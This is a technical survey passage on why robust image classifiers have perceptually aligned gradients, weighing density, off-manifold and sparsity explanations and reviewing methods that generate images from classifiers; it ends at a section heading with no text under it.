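Engineers train robust classifiers to keep the same answer when an image changes slightly. The usual training methods don't explicitly model the data density, p(x), but they visibly change the input gradients. An ordinary network's gradient mostly looks like static, while a robust network's often shows the outline of the object. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) credit this discovery to Tsipras and colleagues (2019), who called the gradients of adversarially trained networks "significantly more human-aligned". Researchers disagree on whether such a network has learned a density over images or has only stopped responding to changes that don't occur in photographs.

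### Training methods that produce the effect

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each training image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\, \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x + \delta), c)$$

The limit ε can apply to the change at each pixel (an ℓ∞ limit) or to the Euclidean length of the whole change (an ℓ2 limit). A gradient-norm penalty is simpler, since it only adds λ‖∇f‖² to the loss. Srinivas and colleagues note that this penalty is equivalent to training on images with Gaussian noise as the number of noise samples goes to infinity.

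Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. They started from ImageNet photographs and followed the gradient of a target class's logit, averaged over 20 noisy copies at each step. The image could change by a Euclidean distance of up to 40, equivalent to changing every pixel of a standard 224 by 224 image by about a tenth of the brightness range. An ordinary network produced a grainy version of the original photograph, but the smoothed network added recognisable features of the target class. The results often lacked overall coherence. For example, one solar dish came out as several overlapping dishes. Noise with a standard deviation of σ = 1 tended to produce a single object, while σ = 0.25 produced scattered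 parts.

Kaur and colleagues also trained the underlying network on noisy images, so their main experiment doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of noisy training. Averaging alone should still help, because it removes small, rapid ripples that can ruin a gradient without affecting the loss. Averaging over noise with standard deviation σ shrinks a wave sin(mx) by a factor of exp(m²σ²/2). For m = 10,000, noise of a quarter of one brightness level shrinks the wave by a factor of about e⁵⁰. However, averaging doesn't determine the part that all the logits share.

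### Testing the density hypothesis

To test their conjecture that gradients look structured when the implied density matches the data, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The baseline used cross-entropy alone. Another network also used Hyvärinen's score-matching loss, applied to the logit of the correct class. Its expensive part is the sum of second derivatives, which they estimated by comparing the logit of a photograph with those of slightly noisy copies:

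$$\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f_c}{\partial x_i^2} \approx \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_v\left[ f_c(x + v) - f_c(x) \right]$$

The slope of the logit drops out because the noise v is equally likely to point in either direction. Training still tended to collapse, with the sum going to minus infinity, but adding a small penalty on the square of the sum prevented this.

A third network had only a gradient-norm penalty. The fourth was trained with "anti-score-matching", which rewards a large positive sum of second derivatives, up to a threshold. This tends to put each training photograph at a low point of the implied density.

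They then generated images by starting from random pixels and climbing the logit of a chosen class, and asked an independently trained classifier to name the class:

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| With gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| With anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

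None of the generated images looked realistic, although those from the score-matched and penalised networks were smoother. Srinivas and Fleuret also compared the implied density at photographs and at noisy copies, which requires only the difference between two logits. The ordinary baseline network gave the noisy copies a higher density than the photographs, so its logits were not log-densities of the data in this experiment.

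Another test used each network's gradients to pick out the pixels least important to the baseline network, replaced those pixels with the image's mean value, and measured how well the baseline still classified the images. The baseline stayed more accurate when the pixels were picked using gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks than when they were picked using its own. The gradients of those two networks seem to show which parts of an image matter for the task, even to a different network.

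### Why a penalty without a density did best

The penalty is one of the two terms of Hyvärinen's loss, but it can't estimate a density on its own. For the single pixel with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the score-matching loss was 200m² − m, where m is the slope of the model's score. The penalty has only the 200m² term, so its minimum is at m = 0, which gives a flat density, instead of at the correct 1/400. Cross-entropy therefore has to keep the gradient from vanishing, and it does so only where the classes differ.

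We can also work out what the penalty does to the part shared by all the logits. Suppose that it applies to the logit of the correct class, as the corresponding term in their score-matching loss does, and that the classifier's probabilities are ideal and stay fixed. Adding g to every logit makes the average penalty at an image

$$\sum_c p(c \mid x)\, \| \nabla f_c(x) + \nabla g(x) \|^2$$

This is smallest when the vectors average to zero. The weighted average of the logit gradients is the gradient of the log-sum-exp, so the best g is minus the log-sum-exp. The implied p(x) is then the same for every image, so in this ideal case the most successful network in the test would assign static the same density as photographs. Each logit gradient also equals the class-probability gradient.

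The test may favour such a network. An independent classifier scores images on features that distinguish one class from another, and missing variety or an implausible background doesn't lower the score. Srinivas and Fleuret leave the result unexplained and conclude that penalised networks implicitly model the density. A more cautious reading is that matching the density helps to produce recognisable images but isn't necessary. The anti-score-matching result doesn't decide between these readings, because that training also makes the logits rougher, which alone could spoil the images.

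### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation that starts from the network's sensitivity to different kinds of change. They assume that realistic images lie on a thin, smooth surface, the data manifold. At each image x, any small change u splits into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it, written P⊥u. A function f of the image is off-manifold robust if changes at right angles account for little of its total response:

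$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left( f(x + P^\perp u) - f(x) \right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\left( f(x + u) - f(x) \right)^2}$$

For small Gaussian noise, ρ is exactly the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface. The proof replaces f(x + u) − f(x) with ∇f · u, which is accurate for small u. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average of (∇f · u)² is σ²‖∇f‖². Projecting the noise first gives σ²‖P⊥∇f‖² by the same argument. The factor σ² cancels, leaving

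$$\rho = \frac{\| P^\perp \nabla f \|^2}{\| \nabla f \|^2}$$

Suppose images have two pixels, and realistic images always have equal brightness in both, so they lie on a line. If a function's gradient is (3, 1), the part along the line is (2, 2), with squared length 8, and the remainder is (1, −1), with squared length 2. The fraction of the squared length that lies off the line, ρ, is therefore 2/10, or 0.2. For the gradient (2, 2), ρ is zero.

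The theorem holds for any differentiable function and any smooth surface, but it doesn't explain why robust training should lower ρ. Srinivas and colleagues give an argument for that, but not a proof. A gradient-norm penalty treats all directions alike, but cross-entropy does not, because the training images vary only along the surface. Training can therefore reduce the gradient at right angles to the surface without making classification harder, but not along it.

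The two-pixel example shows this for a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On realistic images only the sum of the weights matters, so (3, 1) and (2, 2) give the same outputs. Their squared lengths are 10 and 8, and the penalty therefore selects (2, 2), which lies along the data. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous version of the argument for deep networks.

### Signal and distractor

A gradient along the data manifold could still highlight a cloud behind a cow. To explain why it often doesn't, Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into signal and distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels for which the remaining pixels, the distractor, have the same distribution in every class. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

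An ideal classifier's gradient is zero on the distractor because the gradient of a class's log-probability is that class's score minus the weighted average of all the class scores. If brightening a background pixel changes the log-density of cat and dog photographs at the same rate, say −3, then the average is also −3 and the difference is zero.

The definition is slightly too weak for this proof. Suppose two pixels are each light half the time and dark half the time, and the class is whether they match. Neither pixel alone gives any information about the class, so the definition allows us to call one of them the distractor, but the ideal classifier needs both. The proof works if the distractor gives no information about the class even when the signal is known.

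A classifier's gradient can be written as the difference between the outputs of two denoisers, one given the label and one not. If the label gives no information about the background, both denoisers restore the same background, and it cancels. At low noise, both outputs are also close to the surface of realistic images, so the gradient points roughly along that surface.

The word "signal" has a purely statistical meaning here. If cows stand on grass more often than horses do, grass is part of the signal, and an ideal classifier's gradient will include it. So Srinivas and colleagues assume in their cat and dog example that the background has no spurious correlation with the label. They also point out that some datasets have no distractor. For example, in a dataset that mixes ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space, even the background helps identify the class.

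### The comparison with diffusion models

To test this explanation, Srinivas and colleagues trained increasingly robust ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, using gradient penalties, noise and ℓ2 adversarial training. They estimated the data manifold with an autoencoder that had a 128-dimensional latent space. They then moved test images a fixed distance, either along the manifold or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the class probabilities changed.

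With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it. More robust training reduced sensitivity off the surface and left sensitivity along it roughly constant. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The pattern was the same for all the training methods.

They then compared the gradients with scores from diffusion models. They measured the similarity with LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures and agrees well with human judgements. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes on this basis:

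| Regime | Sensitivity off the surface | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | High | Most similar to the score |
| Excessive robustness | Low, and low along the surface too | Poor | Less similar again |

On 64 by 64 ImageNet images, the similarity also peaked and then fell as robustness increased. This is good evidence that more robustness doesn't always make the gradients resemble the data more closely, since a network that doesn't respond to any change in the image can't respond to the object either.

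Another test used images with a known distractor, the letter "A", placed at random above or below a handwritten MNIST digit. An ordinary network was more robust to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. But the letter was always the same "A", which made it an easier distractor than the background of a photograph.

### What the similarity leaves open

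The sensitivity measurements don't show that most of the gradient lies along the data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, while the estimated data surface has only 128. If a network responds equally to small random changes of the same length on and off the surface, 96% of its squared gradient still points off the surface, because 2,944 of the 3,072 dimensions are off it. For that share to fall to half, changes along the surface would have to move the output about 4.8 times as far as changes of the same length off it. A network can therefore become more robust off the surface than along it while ρ is still large.

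The comparison with diffusion models is also inexact. LPIPS was designed for photographs, and two gradient images can be close under it without being equal as vectors. The theorem concerns class-probability gradients, but the experiments used logit gradients. For the CIFAR-10 results in the main comparison, Srinivas and colleagues summed the logit gradients of all ten classes with equal weight and compared the result with the score of p(x). Under the log-density reading, the sum should be weighted by the class probabilities. Srinivas and colleagues found no qualitative difference when they instead compared the gradient of the predicted class's logit with a class-conditional score.

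Cross-entropy, whether on ordinary or altered images, doesn't train the sum of the last layer's weight vectors, so the unweighted sum of the logits depends on the random starting values of those vectors. If the gradient of this sum looks as much like a score as the gradient of the predicted class's logit does, the resemblance may come from the shared earlier layers rather than from the logits being log-densities.

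Srinivas and colleagues use the score as a stand-in for the ideal classifier's gradient because nobody has the ideal classifier for photographs. But the score includes directions that the theorem excludes. For cat photographs, it includes the directions that make the background more typical, where the ideal classifier's gradient is zero. In the two-point example at y = 0.5, the class score is 2.0 and the ideal classifier's gradient is 0.144, so a classifier whose gradient matched the score perfectly would not fit the theorem.

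Off-manifold robustness also conflicts with the gradient being a score. About 96% of the Gaussian noise in a CIFAR-10 picture points off the estimated surface, and a denoiser's main task is to remove it. At a noisy image, the score must therefore be large in the directions that an off-manifold robust classifier ignores. If a classifier ignored these directions completely, even at noisy images, adding σ² times its gradient would leave at least 96% of the noise in place. An ideal classifier can ignore them because the score's components in these directions are nearly the same for every class, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from another to give the classifier's gradient. On this account, the gradients look like parts of objects because they lack most of the score.

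Classifiers in the middle regime are also further from the Bayes-optimal classifier than the name "Bayes-aligned" suggests. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that robust networks are 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 pictures they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for many standard networks. People can easily name most of these pictures, so an ideal classifier of the clean pictures should be far more confident than the robust networks. Low confidence may itself improve the class-probability gradient, which shrinks in proportion to one minus the probability of the class. This factor is seven times as large at 65% confidence as at 95%, so leftover disturbances from training are less likely to swamp the gradient.

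*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) nevertheless builds on this account. It uses adversarially trained networks to define distances between images, partly because the networks' gradients should follow the data manifold. The gradients need to point in realistic directions for this purpose, but they don't have to be scores.

### Adversarial training as energy-based learning

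A rival explanation is that adversarial training indirectly models the data. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) rewrote adversarial training in terms of an energy function. They found that the training makes the energy low and flat around real images, and argued that this is why robust classifiers can generate images.

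The resemblance to a joint energy-based model is clear from how each method changes the weights. With F for the log-sum-exp, x′ for an image sampled from the model and x̃ for an adversarially altered photograph, the two updates follow

$$\text{JEM:}\quad \nabla_\theta f_c(x) - \mathbb{E}\, \nabla_\theta F(x')$$

$$\text{Adversarial training:}\quad \nabla_\theta f_c(\tilde{x}) - \nabla_\theta F(\tilde{x})$$

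JEM training and adversarial training both raise the logit of the correct class and lower a log-sum-exp. A JEM raises the logit at a photograph and lowers the log-sum-exp at its own samples, so it learns which images are common. Adversarial training does both at the same altered image, x̃. If we add the same function g(x) to every logit, its contributions to the two terms cancel, and the attack still finds the same x̃. The adversarial loss therefore leaves p(x) as undetermined as ordinary cross-entropy does. Zhu and colleagues observed flat energy in trained networks, but the architecture or the optimiser must be partly responsible for it.

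Robust classifiers can generate images fairly well. On CIFAR-10, ordinary robust classifiers reached an inception score of 7.50, compared with the 8.76 that Grathwohl and colleagues reported for the first JEM's most confidently labelled samples. Joint Energy Adversarial Training, which Zhu and colleagues proposed, reached 8.80. Because this method changes the training objective to include the energy, its higher score is evidence that the change helps, not that ordinary robust classifiers already contain a density.

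*Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the Lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach. According to Jiang and colleagues, Mirza's group found that attacks aimed at a particular wrong class affect the energy differently from attacks that accept any mistake. Mirza's group also reinterpreted TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and altered images, as an energy-based model. Their classifier is the one whose FID depended so heavily on the starting images.

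Jiang and colleagues plotted the energies of clean, altered and generated CIFAR-10 images. After adversarial training, the energies of clean and altered images almost coincided, but the energies of generated images overlapped with those of clean images much less than in JEMs. If the implied density were accurate and the sampler worked, generated images should have the same energies as clean ones. Adversarial training seems to shape the energy close to the data, where its altered images are.

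### From aligned gradients to robustness

If robustness produces aligned gradients, training for aligned gradients might produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any altered images. They added a loss that is small when each class's logit gradient points in the same direction as a target vector t_k(x):

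$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_k \left( 1 - \cos\left( \nabla_x f_k(x),\, t_k(x) \right) \right)$$

The most principled targets came from a diffusion model. Ganz and colleagues subtracted its unconditional score from its class-conditional score, which by Bayes' rule gives the ideal class-probability gradient. They chose a medium noise level because the two scores are nearly identical at low noise, and at high noise their difference depends little on the particular image. They also tried cruder targets that pointed from the current image to one fixed training image of the class, or to the average of all the class's images.

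The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks are versions of AutoAttack, which includes a random-search attack that doesn't use gradients. The random-search attack matters because training on gradients could defeat gradient-based attacks merely by making the gradients misleading.

| Training | Clean images | Under ℓ2 attack | Under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
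| One fixed image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Average image per class | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Difference of diffusion scores | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Increasing λ made the gradients look more aligned and the network more robust. Adding the loss to TRADES, with a larger network, raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 57.4% to 62.7%. Increasing alignment therefore improves robustness, as well as the reverse.

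The crude targets give the most informative results in the table. A vector from the current picture to a fixed image r is, up to scale, the score of an isotropic Gaussian centred on r. A Gaussian centred on one cat picture is a very poor model of all cat photographs, yet this target accounts for most of the gain in robustness to ℓ2 attacks. It may work because it makes the logits vary smoothly. A fixed image of random noise for each class would be a useful control, since it would provide equally smooth targets that don't resemble any object.

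Good targets mattered more for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. The one-image target gave 15.5% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, compared with 61.0% for the diffusion target and 43.0% for ℓ2 adversarial training. So an accurate difference of scores can make a network much more robust, even though a ResNet became fairly robust without one.

### Sparse gradients and score-like gradients

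Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain one part of the effect without any density. An ℓ∞ attack can move every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For small ε, the worst loss is therefore about

$$L(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Adversarial training thus penalises the gradient's ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Such penalties tend to make many entries zero or nearly zero, which leaves a cleaner map. Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this link between adversarial training and the ℓ1 norm for networks with one hidden layer. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible loss, training selects one that minimises a combination of the gradient's average ℓ1 norm and a measure of complexity. This result holds in the limit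 as the data and the network grow and the attack and weight decay shrink at suitable rates.

The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training that is equivalent to the original only for certain losses. It also assumes that the data have positive density everywhere in the region considered, whereas Srinivas and colleagues assume that the data lie on a thin surface. In experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger ℓ∞ limits gave gradients with a smaller ℓ1 norm and more entries near zero, as predicted.

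The argument that a classifier can become robust off the data surface without losing accuracy also depends on the choice of norm. It relies on Euclidean length, as in the gradient penalties and ℓ2 attacks that Srinivas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. In the two-pixel example, the weights (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0) all have an ℓ1 norm of 4, so an ℓ∞ attack can change the output by the same amount for each. Training against that attack therefore doesn't favor (2, 2), the only one that lies along the data.

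Sparsity can't be the whole explanation of aligned gradients, however, because a gradient can resemble an object without being sparse. Lunk and colleagues found that ℓ2 adversarial training did not make gradients sparser, but Srinivas and colleagues found aligned gradients after such training. Kaur and colleagues also found them with Gaussian smoothing.

Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, compared a robust classifier's gradient with a learned score for correcting the intermediate images of a generator that gradually turns noise into pictures. They ran the generator backwards from real CIFAR-10 pictures to find out what its intermediate images should look like. A score network learned the distribution of these images by denoising, and an adversarially trained classifier learned to tell them from the intermediate images that the generator produced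 when run forwards.

With corrections at all 11 stages, the score network improved the FID from 4.34 to 3.37, and the classifier improved it to 3.48. For a second generator, the score network improved the FID from 4.29 to 3.38, and the classifier improved it to 3.63. The classifier did nearly as well, but this task suits it because the correction depends only on how two distributions differ. Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients were unstable, and additional corrections did not consistently improve the images.

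## Drawing images from a classifier

Most ways of drawing an image from a classifier are versions of one update rule, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write with three terms:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a\, \nabla \log p(c \mid x_n) + b\, \nabla \log p(x_n) + d\, \varepsilon_n$$

The first term makes the image more likely to belong to class c, the second makes it more probable as an image, and the third adds random noise. If a = b = η and d = √(2η), this is Langevin sampling from p(x | c). A classifier trained only on labels reliably supplies only the first term, so the methods differ mainly in how they obtain the other two.

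### Climbing without a prior

Activation maximisation, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2009, sets b and d to zero. It usually starts from random pixels and follows the gradient of a logit, a log-probability or an internal unit's activation. With an ordinary classifier, this typically produces a fine, noisy pattern that the classifier labels with high confidence but people can't recognise. Setting b to zero amounts to assuming that all pixel arrays are equally probable.

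Even if the density were perfect, climbing it would find peaks instead of samples. Suppose the pixels in a 64 by 64 grey image are independent, each with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The most probable image is a uniform grey square, and a typical sample has a log-density about 2,048 lower. Yet every sample looks like static, because static images far outnumber nearly uniform ones, even though each is less probable individually. The most probable images under the first JEM, which show centred objects on white backgrounds, may be unrepresentative for a similar reason.

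The noise determines how close a procedure comes to sampling. If its standard deviation is τ√(2η) instead of √(2η), the walk samples from the density raised to the power 1/τ². At τ = 0.1 the power is 100, so almost all the probability lies near the highest peaks, and at τ = 0 the walk is plain gradient ascent. Gradient ascent from different random images tends to end at similar pictures, so we learn less from ten of them than from ten samples.

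The choice of output to raise also matters. The gradient of the probability is the class-probability gradient multiplied by the probability, so it nearly vanishes when the class starts out improbable. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this explains some early failures. Raising the log-probability avoids the problem. Raising the logit avoids it too, but can also raise the logits of similar classes. For example, a picture made for "hartebeest" also strongly activates "impala", another antelope. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better-looking pictures from logits, but consider probabilities a principled choice when a strong generative model constrains the image. This fits the update rule, where the class-probability gradient is the right term only if something else supplies p(x).

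### Blurring, jitter and other hand-made priors

The simplest remedy is to write the missing term by hand. Shrinking all pixel values slightly towards their mean at each step corresponds to a Gaussian p(x). Adding a penalty λ(x₁ − x₂)² on neighbouring pixels amounts to assuming that their difference is Gaussian with variance 1/(2λ). Blurring the image at each step works like a penalty that grows with the fineness of the pattern, but it removes real edges along with the noise.

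Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so the climb raises the average logit over shifted copies. Suppose one-pixel stripes raise the logit by 5 in one position and lower it by 5 when shifted by a pixel. Their average effect is zero, so the climb does not favor them. It still favors the outline of a cow, which raises the logit in both positions. Jitter also corrects for checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Olah and colleagues trace part of the noise to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, both of which create these patterns.

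Blurring the gradient, unlike blurring the image, is a form of preconditioning. It changes how fast each pattern grows but not where the logit's peaks are. Because a logit has many peaks, blurring the gradient can still lead gradient ascent to a different image.

Hand-made priors improve local texture more than layout. A picture for "bell pepper" often contains scattered pieces of pepper, because adding another patch of shiny green skin is an easy way to raise the logit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such a picture doesn't show whether the network learned the shape of a whole pepper.

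### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, changed the way the image is represented. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into lists of 512 numbers, with similar lists for images and captions that match. The similarity between the image's list and that of a text prompt takes the place of the logit. The image is a sum of components P_r, with sizes from 1 by 1 up to 224 by 224, all enlarged to full size:

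$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \tanh\Big( \sum_r \text{resize}(P_r) \Big)$$

The tanh keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Each of 100 steps adjusts all the components together to raise the average similarity over 32 copies of the image, each randomly shifted by up to 56 pixels and with added noise of standard deviation 0.2. Fort and Whitaker averaged the gradients of three CLIP models, although one was enough. They also gave the prompt "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight to keep the subject's name from appearing as text in the image. The procedure uses no trained image generator.

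Changing the pixels directly produced noise. Adding shifts, noise and several models gave the images some structure, and adding the components gave coherent pictures of volcanoes, city streets and flags. Fort and Whitaker report no FID or similar score.

The components don't rule out any image, because the full-size one can represent every image by itself. They act as a preconditioner, changing how quickly different patterns grow. The gradient for a coarse component is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels it covers. If brightening any pixel raises the similarity at the same rate, the 1 by 1 component changes the picture 50,176 times as much as the full-size one, because the picture has 50,176 pixels. One-pixel stripes grow very slowly because they cancel out in the coarse components.

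Fort and Whitaker present the power spectrum of their pictures as evidence that the method finds natural images, because the power falls with the square of the spatial frequency, as it does in photographs. But the components would produce roughly this spectrum even if the gradient were white noise. A pattern with f cycles across the image gets a step proportional to the sum of 1/r² over all resolutions r above 2f, which is about 1/(2f). Its amplitude therefore falls as 1/f and its power as 1/f². The recognisable objects, such as volcanoes, are better evidence about CLIP, because the preconditioner contains no information about what they look like.

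The 512 numbers CLIP computes for a photograph also retain a good deal of information about it. When Fort and Whitaker used these numbers as the target instead of those for a prompt, gradient ascent recovered the photograph's main objects, layout and colours, but not its details. Some CLIP models produced much worse pictures than others for no obvious reason, so a poor picture is weak evidence that a network has learned little about images.

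### The Discriminative Score Function

Activation maximisation needs a class or unit, and Direct Ascent Synthesis needs a prompt or a reference picture. The Discriminative Score Function (DSF) of Lee and colleagues needs neither. It starts from a measure of similarity between two images called the loss tangent kernel:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta \ell(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(x')$$

Two images are similar if a small training step on one would also reduce the loss on the other. The average similarity of an image x to the training set is ∇_θ ℓ(x) · ḡ, where ℓ is the loss, θ is the network's weights, and ḡ is the average weight gradient over the training images. Changing x to increase this similarity should therefore bring x closer to the data.

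Computing ḡ requires the training images, so Lee and colleagues replace it with the weights. If a network has finished training with weight decay of strength ρ, then ḡ + ρθ = 0, so −θ points in the same direction as ḡ. They also replace the training loss with one that needs no labels:

$$\ell(x) = 1 - \cos\big( h(A_1 x),\, h(A_2 x) \big)$$

A₁ and A₂ are random alterations, such as crops, noise, colour changes and blanked-out patches, and h gives the network's internal features. The loss is zero if the two altered copies have features pointing in the same direction. Starting from random noise, each step goes as follows:

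1. Make two altered copies of the image and compute ℓ.
2. Differentiate ℓ with respect to the weights of selected late layers, which gives a gradient g_l for each layer l.
3. Compare these gradients with the weights θ_l, using sums of absolute values:

$$L(x) = \sum_l \left\| \frac{g_l}{\| g_l \|_1} + \frac{\theta_l}{\| \theta_l \|_1} \right\|_1$$

4. Differentiate L with respect to the image, move the image in the direction that lowers L, and clamp the pixel values.

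For a layer with weights (3, 1), a gradient of (−6, −2) contributes 0 to L and a gradient of (6, 2) contributes 2, the maximum. Each step takes more computation than in ordinary activation maximisation because L already contains a derivative and must be differentiated again. Generating images in batches of 50 took about 1.5 seconds per image on an A6000 graphics processor.

Lee and colleagues applied the same rule to three public networks. A ResNet trained to classify ImageNet mostly gave single objects. DETR, which locates objects in photographs, gave scenes with several object-like regions. DINOv2, which learned image features without labels, gave broader natural-looking scenes. Adding noise and gradually shortening the steps reduced the artefacts in the DINOv2 pictures. The differences between the networks suggest that much of the content comes from the weights. Lee and colleagues don't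 report a run on an untrained network, which would show how much comes from the architecture, the alterations and the smoothness penalty used in some runs. They also don't report an FID.

The DSF can also replace the b term in the update rule, with another network supplying the class. For example, Lee and colleagues combined the field of DINOv2 with the class-probability gradient of a ResNet. In a photograph of a chimpanzee, this kind of combination turned a patch of light in the background into the head of an iguana and changed little else.

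### The calibration test

The best quantitative evidence for the DSF comes from compressing a network. Engineers save memory by storing a network's numbers with fewer bits, and they need example images to find out what range of values to expect in each layer. Lee and colleagues compressed DINOv2 using 100 images from each of several sources. They then classified ImageNet photographs by finding the nearest neighbour in the compressed network's features:

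| Source of the 100 images | Accuracy at 8 bits | Accuracy at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 65.9% | 58.0% |
| DSF | 65.9% | 58.9% |
| RegCache | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 59.2% | 7.7% |
| MimiQ | 58.8% | 7.8% |

RegCache and MimiQ are earlier methods that also work without real photographs. The DSF pictures were as useful as photographs, so they must produce roughly the right range of activations in DINOv2. This is a weaker property than matching the distribution of photographs. The same network generated the pictures and was tested with them, and they could produce the right activations in it while looking wrong or lacking variety.

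### Whether the DSF is a score

Once L is averaged over the random alterations, it is a single function of the image. If the pixel range is bounded, −∇L is therefore formally the score of a density proportional to exp(−L).

However, this density cannot be close to that of photographs. Each layer contributes between 0 and 2 to L. With 50 layers, L varies by at most 100, so no image can be more than e¹⁰⁰, or about 2¹⁴⁴, times as probable as the average array. A photograph of only 64 by 64 pixels should be about 2¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable. A perfect sampler for exp(−L) would therefore return static almost every time. Multiplying L by a very large constant would make photographs more probable, but the derivation doesn't determine that constant. Recognisable pictures appear because the procedure reaches much lower values of L than samples from exp(−L) would have.

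The derivation doesn't establish a link to the data's density either. Lee and colleagues motivate it by analogy with kernel density estimation, which adds up a positive bump around each training image. The loss tangent kernel, however, can be negative, and it is zero for any image whose loss can't be reduced further by changing the weights, including images the network has learned perfectly. Dividing by the length of the gradient removes this bias against well-learned images, but it produces a different kernel from the one the derivation started with.

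Replacing ḡ with −θ is exact only for the loss that the network was trained on, at the end of training with weight decay. The ResNet was trained to classify, not to minimise the invariance loss. Lee and colleagues justify the replacement by noting that both losses fall during training, but two losses can fall together and still have different gradients. They describe −θ as a practical stand-in and do not claim that it equals ḡ for every network.

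Even the true average gradient may not resemble the gradient of any single image. Suppose a layer has two weights and the training set consists of two images, with gradients (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The average is (−1, 0), so weight decay gives weights along (1, 0). Each training image contributes 1.33 to L, while an image with a gradient of (−1, 0) contributes 0. Descending L would therefore lead away from both training images and towards an image in between, if one exists.

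The field also depends on details of the weights that don't affect the network's outputs. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged for every image. If a layer has weights (1, 1), one into each of two units, and a gradient of (−1, −1), it contributes 0 to L. Rescaling the first unit in this way changes the weights to (10, 1), the gradient to (−0.1, −1), and the contribution to 1.64. Weight decay favours a particular balance between incoming and outgoing weights, so the field isn't entirely arbitrary for a fully trained network. Still, the DSF is closer to activation maximisation with an unusual objective than to sampling from a learned distribution.

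### A robust classifier and a seed from the training data

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, returned to the class-probability gradient but used a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images. Their update rule is

$$x_{n+1} = \Pi\left( x_n + \eta\, \nabla \log p(c \mid x_n) \right)$$

where Π moves the image back if it has strayed too far from the starting image. For ImageNet they took 60 steps and allowed a Euclidean distance of 40, the same limit that Kaur and colleagues used.

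The starting image, or seed, is a random draw from a Gaussian with the mean μ_c and covariance of the training images of class c. For a class with m images x_i, such a draw has the same distribution as

$$x_0 = \mu_c + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_i z_i\, (x_i - \mu_c)$$

where the z_i are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The seed is therefore a random blend of training photographs, which Santurkar and colleagues computed at a quarter of the full width and height. It looks like blurred patches of colour, but it already has plausible colours and a rough layout, and the distance limit preserves much of both. Differences between seeds also account for the variety of the final images, since the climb itself contains no noise.

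On ImageNet, the images had an inception score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, the leading generator at the time, and 332 for real training images. But their FID was much worse, at 36.0 against 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues explain this discrepancy by noting that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, and that the inception score is higher when another network classifies images confidently. On CIFAR-10, their inception score was only 7.5, compared with 9.2 for BigGAN.

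They also used the robust classifier to sharpen photographs they had shrunk eightfold. The results looked crisper than those from ordinary interpolation, but pixel accuracy rose only from 21.30 to 21.53 decibels. The class-probability gradient adds features typical of the class, which may not match the original photograph.

### Wang and Torr's added machinery

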